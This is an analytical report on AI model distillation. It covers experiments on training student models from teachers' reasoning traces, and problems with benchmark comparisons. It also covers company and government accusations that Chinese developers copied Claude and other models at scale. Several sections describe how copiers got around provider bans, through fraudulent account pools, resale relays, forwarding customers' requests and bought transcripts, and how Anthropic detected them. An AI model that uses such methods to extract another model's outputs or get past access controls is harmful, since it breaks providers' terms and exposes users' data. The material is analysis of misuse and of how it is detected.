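The student models of 2025 learned from reasoning traces, which show how to reach an answer, while the earlier ones learned from ChatGPT's finished replies to everyday questions. The 2025 students also started from much better models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 84% of the MATH problems before any training on Gemini's traces. The later researchers also tested mainly mathematics, science and programming, the subjects they had trained for, where the earlier experiment had also found that imitation works.

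None of these experiments changed only one of those conditions, so they can't show how much each contributed. Training the old LLaMA models on R1's traces, or a recent Qwen model on the old ChatGPT conversations, would help. But the 2023 and 2025 researchers, who got opposite results, both explain them by saying that fine-tuning brings out what a model learned in pre-training. If they are right, the base model a copier can get limits how good a cheap imitation can be, and better open-weight models make every teacher model more useful to copiers.

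The old finding about facts has held up better than the one about reasoning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. A few thousand traces can teach a model a method that applies to many problems, but only the facts that appear in those traces.

### The strongest teacher is often not the best

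*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments to find the best recipe for a reasoning dataset. Each experiment changed one step of the recipe and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 31,600 examples. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though DeepSeek-R1 outscored it on several of the paper's tests, including by 8 points on GPQA and 23 points on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

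| Teacher | Student's average after programming data | Student's average after mathematics data |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

The untrained student averages about 31 on the same eight tests, so training on answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, made it slightly worse. The student's programming score fell from about 17 to 0.5 after it trained on that teacher's programming answers. A drop that large suggests that the student stopped giving answers in a usable form rather than that it forgot how to program.

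Guha and colleagues used a student from the same company as QwQ, so the two models may have suited each other. The s1 team got a different result when it replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. R1 is the stronger model, and its student scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, up from 26.7% with Gemini's traces. But when the team tried Claude 3.7, the student did worse than with R1. The team did not publish the Claude scores.

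With Olmo 3, the problem appeared later in training. The student had already learned from more than two million examples, many of them written by QwQ and R1. Further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B, one of the few strong models with visible reasoning, lowered its performance. The developers took this as a sign that the student was near the limit of what it could learn by imitation. They still got some use out of the new traces by pairing each one with a worse answer and training the student to prefer the better one.

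In more recent comparisons, changing the teacher made only a small difference to the student's score. In *AgentMath* (2025), the student learned to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. It scored 60.5% on AIME 2024 with DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher and 59.3% with a large Qwen3 model. The student also ran code more often when its teacher had done so. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with the newer V4-Flash raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 80.6% to 81.0%. That difference could be chance, because there was only one training run for each teacher.

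One possible explanation is Busbridge and colleagues' capacity gap, in which a student may be unable to imitate a teacher that is much more capable. The level of detail in the traces may also matter, because a small student may need steps that a strong teacher leaves out. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the traces of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models as concise and those of R1 as more detailed.

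Lambert argues that if a free open-weight model is often the best teacher, keeping copiers away from the strongest closed models will achieve less, and that open models may be easier to learn from because anyone can adapt them. But these experiments used small students and tasks that every teacher could do fairly well. A teacher can't show a student how to solve problems that the teacher can't solve. Lambert cites a set of research-level physics problems, on which American companies are far ahead, as an example of where distillation is probably very useful.

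### Gains outside the training data

The OpenThoughts experiments also show how training on one subject affects performance in others. Before training, the student averaged about 46% on the mathematics tests, 29% on the science tests and 17% on the programming tests. After it trained on QwQ's mathematics answers alone, its mathematics score rose to 71.6% and its science score to 53.2%, but its programming score fell to 10.9%. Training on programming answers alone raised all three scores.

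The untrained student scored 24.6% on GPQA, about what guessing would give with four options, so part of its gain in science may have come from learning to work through a question and mark its answer properly. The finished model, OpenThinker3-7B, was trained on 1.2 million examples from all three subjects. Guha and colleagues kept some tests aside until the end. On a new mathematics competition, the model scored 42.7%, up from 2.0% before training. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many disciplines, it scored 10.2%, down from 12.7% before training.

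The Olmo 3 paper reports tests of a wider range of skills, including solving logic puzzles, following formatting instructions, and answering open-ended questions, with the answers judged by another AI model.

| Model | MATH | Logic puzzles | Following instructions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 7 billion parameters | 87.9 | 26.1 | 59.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 94.5 | 34.9 | 51.7 | 24.0 |
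| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 95.1 | 66.5 | 88.2 | 52.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 95.1 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 60.5 |

OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen 3 8B score almost the same on MATH, but Qwen 3 8B solves more than twice as many of the logic puzzles. According to *Olmo 3*, the smaller Qwen 3 models were also distilled from a larger one, so the gap is not a general weakness of distillation. Alibaba owned the larger model and could use it to train any skill it liked.

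A copier can widen its student's abilities in the same way, by collecting data for each skill. In a test on an earlier Olmo model, the developers started with a set of reasoning examples and added as many as 100,000 examples of following precise instructions. The student's score for following instructions rose from 35.7% to 70.4%, while its MATH score did not change.

Agentic skills, which a model needs for long tasks with software tools, are harder to judge from these studies. *AgentMath* covers tool use only within mathematics. DeepSeek published no scores for its students on real software engineering, and even R1 improved only modestly there over DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 42.0% for V3. On AIME, R1 led by more than 40 points.

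Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes stronger claims, based on the company's own research. It reports that distillation can significantly improve a model's agentic work, coding and logical reasoning with fewer exchanges than copiers took from Claude. It also reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

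Neither statement comes with a full study. Anthropic does not identify the student model or report the number of exchanges or the scores. The campaigns it describes ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, so "fewer" could mean very different costs.

The claim about dangerous abilities is plausible, given that mathematics answers alone improved a student's science scores. A base model may know a lot of biology but reason poorly about it, and a teacher's traces on other subjects could improve that reasoning. But the student that improved in science also got worse at programming, so a gain in one ability doesn't guarantee gains in others. Anthropic would also need to show that the increase in dangerous abilities depended on the frontier teacher. Training the same base model on traces from an open-weight teacher, or with reinforcement learning, might have raised them just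 as much.

If Anthropic is right, a provider can't stop others from copying a dangerous ability just by refusing questions about it. A copier could train a model on the ordinary coding and reasoning answers that the provider sells to everyone, and that model could still get better at designing a pathogen or an attack.

### What a matching score can hide

When a student matches its teacher on a test, the test may be too easy to separate them. The students distilled from R1 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters differ by only 1.5 points on MATH but by 17 on AIME. Epoch AI finds it suspicious that the apparent savings from distillation are so much larger on MATH than on GPQA, and warns that developers may have tuned distilled models to particular benchmarks.

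A student can also do well because the test resembles its training data. The original s1 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 without extra thinking, but only 26.7% on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's release. Harder problems in 2025 could also explain some of the drop. Muennighoff and colleagues had removed training examples that shared a run of eight words with their test questions, and DeepSeek used a similar filter with runs of ten words. DeepSeek acknowledges that such filters miss paraphrases, so tests from before 2024 may have leaked into its training data.

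Even the ranking of two students can depend on who runs the test. On GPQA, Guha and colleagues measured 53.7% for OpenThinker3-7B and 33.2% for the R1 student with 7 billion parameters, a gap of 20.5 points. DeepSeek reported 49.1% for the R1 student, which would shrink the gap to less than 5 points. The developers of Olmo 3 got the opposite order, with 54.4% for the R1 student and 47.6% for OpenThinker3-7B. Differences in the prompt, the length limit or how the final answer is extracted can produce gaps like these.

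DeepSeek reported its students' results only on mathematics, science and programming tests. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended questions, DeepSeek measured R1 at 87.6%. When the Olmo 3 developers gave the same test to the 32-billion-parameter student, it scored 26.2%. The two teams may have run the test differently, but DeepSeek's table gave readers no reason to expect such a large gap.

Asking people which model they prefer does not solve the problem either. Epoch AI reports that voters chose GPT-5 over GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although "mini" models do considerably worse on some benchmarks. Voters may be judging style more than accuracy, as raters did when comparing ChatGPT with its imitators in 2023.

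## Copying campaigns reported by companies and governments

A company that sells access to a model can see its customers' requests and the model's answers, but not what customers do with those answers. Most of what the public knows about unauthorised distillation comes from companies that searched their records of these exchanges for signs of copying. Nearly all the published counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses.

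### Accusations in early 2026

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, and in February 2026 it sent a memo about it to the US House committee on China. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both accused China-based firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. Google's security researchers also wrote about the practice in a threat report. In its summary, Google Cloud lists "model extraction" first among five kinds of AI misuse and treats it as intellectual property theft and a business risk for anyone who sells access to a model.

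Anthropic's disclosure from the same February is far more detailed. Of the 16 million exchanges, Anthropic attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted Claude's coding and use of software tools. DeepSeek targeted its reasoning, and also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Some of DeepSeek's requests were for inoffensive answers to questions on politically sensitive subjects, such as dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

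A single request from such a campaign can look like any other customer's. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because variations of one request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It then used network addresses and the technical data attached to each request to work out who was behind the accounts. This data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

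Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch quickly to a better model too, but Anthropic could also compare the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans.

If Anthropic describes these records accurately, they are good evidence that people at the three firms sent the requests. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the records contain. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank that favours stronger protection of American AI, says the counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

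### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

Anthropic next accused operators linked to Alibaba. In a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June 2026, it said they had made about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). In September, Anthropic published much larger numbers when it accused seven Chinese firms of distilling Claude since February. It gave counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from those counts, counting "May to July" as 92 days.

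| Firm | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September disclosure | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
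| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in the February disclosure. Interconnects' judgement that DeepSeek's copying was probably negligible applied only to the February number.

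The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are also hard to reconcile, because Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day in the period covered by the June letter but would have had to average at least 2.2 million a day from 6 June onwards to reach 151 million by the end of July. That rate is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Either Alibaba sped up greatly after early June, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed when it wrote to the Senate.

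If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Interconnects guessed for the February campaigns, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 8% to 21% of the text Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen2.5. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $23 million to $57 million before any grey-market discount.

### An exchange is not always a training example

The counts include several activities besides collecting answers to train on. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build infrastructure for developing models and environments for reinforcement learning, and to help with research on model architecture. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. It also had Claude score training data and write new tasks. Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers and to reconstruct the software projects its users had been working on.

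All of this helps a developer and breaks Anthropic's rules, since the company doesn't sell Claude in China. But when an engineer has Claude fix a bug in training software, the student model never trains on the reply. The 151 million exchanges could therefore include far fewer training examples, but Anthropic does not publish how many.

It is also uncertain how many exchanges each firm was responsible for. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool, some of whose accounts also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but the more firms share a network of accounts, the harder it is to assign each exchange to the right one. The counts may also be too low, because Anthropic can count only what it detects.

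Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's output to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But even a perfect count of exchanges with Claude would not measure how much its answers improved those models.

### Transfer stations and resold transcripts

Chinese developers that want Claude's answers generally go through services called transfer stations. The operator opens thousands of accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, or uses access keys stolen from legitimate customers. It sends its own customers' requests through those accounts and switches to another if the model provider bans one. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

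As SCSP points out, using a relay does not by itself prove that a customer is distilling. Many customers presumably just want a good chatbot or coding assistant in a country where they can't buy one directly. Anthropic therefore needs further evidence, such as repetitive requests or a link to a developer's staff, before it can call the traffic a copying campaign.

Some operators also save the exchanges that pass through their service, often without their customers' knowledge, and sell the transcripts to AI developers. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it bought from such vendors. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs, which may be how Anthropic found out about the purchases.

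A developer that buys transcripts does not need to send the provider any requests. The transcripts come from real users with ordinary purposes, so they would not show the repetitive pattern that Anthropic looks for. If the developer had used another company's model to write its software, Anthropic might never have noticed. The published counts probably miss most of the trade in transcripts.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own transfer station through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect exchanges for training. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. A company could also run such a service for the income, since there is plenty of demand, and Anthropic does not describe any transcripts from the service reaching MiniMax's training data.

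### Customers who asked Kimi and got Claude

In the September disclosure, Anthropic accuses two developers of selling Claude's answers as their own. It reports that over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed the replies to its customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi models. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same with selected users who reached its models through outside coding tools.

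Forwarding also saves a copier from having to find realistic questions for the teacher, because customers supply them. If the customer is paying, the fee may cover part of the cost of the answer.

Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract foreign developers whose sessions it could use. The evidence is mainly the timing, since most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending.

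Forwarding also exposed the customers' data to an American company. Anthropic says an engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise sent internal code and working passwords from several companies to Kimi, and that a request to DeepSeek contained credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

These details make the accusation easier to test than the claims about training. Moonshot's customers could compare their own records with Anthropic's, if both sides agreed. The accusation also affects how people judge Chinese models. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, a report for a Taiwanese news site, that a customer who praises an answer that Claude wrote is partly praising Claude. A tester who downloads and runs Kimi's published weights avoids this problem, but one who uses the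 online service may not. Anthropic does not report what share of Moonshot's traffic the 300,000 requests represented, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (which Anthropic calls Zhipu). The agencies list the models each company used, including versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. More broadly, they claim that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

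The agencies base this claim on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, not how much of their models' ability came from those answers. A company can send millions of requests and still put most of its work into pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments. To show that distillation is the core, the agencies would need to know what the companies' models could do without it, or at least how the companies divided their spending and staff.

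The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. A more basic problem with this list is that most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both, which the table compares with the American models on the list.

| American model on the list | Released | Next DeepSeek release in the V3 or R1 series |
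|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | early August 2025 | V3.1, late August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

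The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. OpenAI did not use either name as listed.

If "R1 and V3" means the whole series, DeepSeek could have trained some later version on every model in the table. The entry for MiniMax supports this reading. The agencies write that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out. The agencies seem to use a model's name for all its later versions too, which here would include M2.1, released in December.

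Even on that reading, the dates are inconsistent. The period the agencies give for DeepSeek ends in mid-2025, but Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after that. Either the period is too short or some of the models don't belong on the list.

The mistake matters most for the original R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. The only models on the list that predate R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, and none of them writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, does, but it is not on the list. DeepSeek may still have used American models for R1, since the agencies date its campaign to late 2024, but their list is not evidence that R1 learned its reasoning from those models.

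Surprisingly, Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use it. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers and trained on its answers without deceiving anybody.

The agencies may hold secret intelligence that supports their claims, but at least some of what they published comes from the companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they point to industry disclosures of huge proxy networks, and they repeat the account of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, which Anthropic had published in February. Their advisory is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the companies' claims. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies give no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

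### Fifteen days between Fable 5 and Kimi K3

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. That month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of having distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers were used to train K3, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, and AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had enough time to distill Fable.

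*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. The gap may have been longer, because Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, is dated 9 June, about five weeks before K3.

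Even 15 days would rule out only part of the accusation. Moonshot could not have pre-trained a model of that size in two weeks, so K3 can't have got its basic knowledge from Fable. But fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is quick, and within days a company with thousands of chips could do a far larger run than the one by Muennighoff and colleagues. Moonshot could therefore have fine-tuned a nearly finished model on Fable's answers.

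It is unclear whether Moonshot trained K3 on data from Fable 5. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated their claim that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 for this purpose. Two days later, Anthropic described campaigns against its Opus models, which are less powerful than Fable. It said that only one of its distillation cases had involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it described was an unsuccessful one by Zhipu. Anthropic published only some of its cases, so the omission does not refute the agencies' claim. But it casts some doubt on the claim, because Anthropic had the records and a strong interest in reporting such a campaign, and it accused Moonshot of much else.

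### How the accused firms and the Chinese government replied

The accused firms have said very little. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September disclosure, and DeepSeek did not answer questions sent outside office hours, according to 林. Alibaba had not replied to a request from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since lawyers might advise it whether or not the company had copied a model. Xian's post is the most specific reply from anyone at these firms, and it addresses only one model.

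The Chinese government has answered more often. In July, the Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation over Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. After the agencies' advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also threatened countermeasures. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to "unfounded accusations" but had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

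None of these statements addresses particular accounts, dates or requests. The ministry's argument that everyone distils also does little to support its denial, because the firms would need that excuse only if they had distilled.

Anthropic's critics have a better point about its motives. It sells models that compete with Qwen and Kimi, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls that would hold its competitors back. Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is himself connected to an accused company, since Anthropic named SenseTime less than three months later. But the disclosures also embarrass Anthropic, because they show that firms it had banned sent its models millions of requests a day.

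The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use and, as 林 notes, DeepSeek's terms for R1 explicitly allow people to train other models on its output, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid this. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models but objects to rivals doing so without authorisation.

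## How far the followers lag, and how much they owe to copying

Counts of exchanges measure how heavily Chinese developers used American models, but not how much that use improved their own models. One clue is how closely the Chinese models follow the leading ones. Testers usually express this as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well as the follower does now. Recent estimates for the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, range from about two to eight months.

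### The latest measurements

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
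|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model.

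Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had reported an average of three months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, finds longer lags. In April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

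The lag also varies by ability. In hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

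### How a score becomes a number of months

A given gap in scores represents a shorter lag when the leaders were improving faster. On 3 December, Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's scale, K3.1 Pro 337 and Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, 368. The 14 points between Ergo and K3.1 Pro convert to 84 days of lag, while the 31 points between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 convert to only 93 days, because the best closed score rose faster in the autumn than in the summer.

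The best closed score also jumps when a new model comes out, so a small error in a follower's score can change its lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5.1 had scored 149.7 the previous November, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scored 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, K2.6's lag is 153 days. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, K2.6 would match GPT-5 and lag by 256 days, while at the top it would have been ahead of every closed model then on sale. This range overstates the uncertainty in the lag somewhat, because an error in the scale would shift the closed models' scores too.

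Fitting a trend avoids the jumps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this with data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. If closed models' task length doubles at a steady rate, then:

lag = doubling time × log₂(closed models' task length ÷ open models' task length)

By Mozilla's figures, the leaders' task length doubles every 5.5 months and is 1.74 times that of open models, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log₂ 1.74). Mozilla also finds that open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in under a year. That is unlikely if they depend on the leaders' answers or ideas, because they would have less to learn as they drew level.

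Old benchmarks become too easy, so testers need a way to compare models tested on different benchmarks. CAISI uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each model. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points higher solves about 91% of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, instead changes its benchmarks from one era to the next and sets the best result in each era to 100.

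### Why the measures disagree

Two testers can give very different lags for the same model. The table compares CAISI's results with lags on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, as calculated by the blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag in CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | about 6 months |

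CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 suggest one reason. The lag looks short on tests that every strong model nearly passes, and long on harder ones.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
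| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

PortBench is also private, so developers can't train for it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 did badly on ExploitBench, which is public.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 on which K3 beat Opus 4.8 and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5.

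CAISI's tests are better evidence on difficult work, where dangerous abilities are most likely to appear. The shorter lags may be closer to what customers notice in everyday use. All these measures start from the release of a closed model, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For copying, the release date is the more useful starting point, because outsiders can't collect a model's answers before they can use it.

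### How much compute copying might save

A short lag could come from copying, good research or both. CyberScoop quotes the American agencies as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy. A November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

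Epoch AI asked how companies with little compute keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A better algorithm doesn't change that ratio if both sides can use it, so the followers can close the gap only through savings that the leaders don't get.

Epoch AI doubts that followers invent better methods faster than leaders do, because experiments need compute and leaders can pay more for talent. Ideas spread in both directions between leaders and followers, and using them takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Even a company that understood a rival's new method immediately might need three months for a training run.

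Distillation clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI estimates that it reduces the compute needed severalfold, though probably less than tenfold, but this is a weak inference from cases involving different kinds of savings. Olmo 3 saved training data, while OpenAI's "mini" models probably save parameters, and neither saving converts easily into compute.

Epoch AI's figures for individual models allow a rough check. It estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored less than two ECI points lower, with about one-eleventh of the compute. Barnett cites rates of algorithmic progress of 3 to 60 times a year, which would account for a factor of 1.7 to 7 over 173 days. That leaves a factor of about 1.6 to 7 for everything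 else, including copying and Moonshot's own research. This fits Epoch AI's estimate, but it would also fit a much smaller effect of copying.

If Epoch AI is right, copying keeps followers close but doesn't let them catch up while they have a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because China would find it hard to expand chip production quickly. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, said the gap might be widening.

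### The case that copying matters less

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that Chinese developers copy, but thinks the copied answers matter mainly at an early stage. He says a developer first fine-tunes its base model on roughly a million prompts with high-quality answers. If those answers include a rival's reasoning traces, the model learns ways of reasoning from them, as well as recurring phrases. He says this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. The longer work of filtering and reinforcement learning comes afterwards.

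Lambert also rejects the idea that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He argues that they could not afford to have Fable grade as many attempts as this training requires, and that a model's grades are too unreliable to help much. He grants that DeepSeek had Claude grade some answers, but thinks there were too few to have had a substantial effect.

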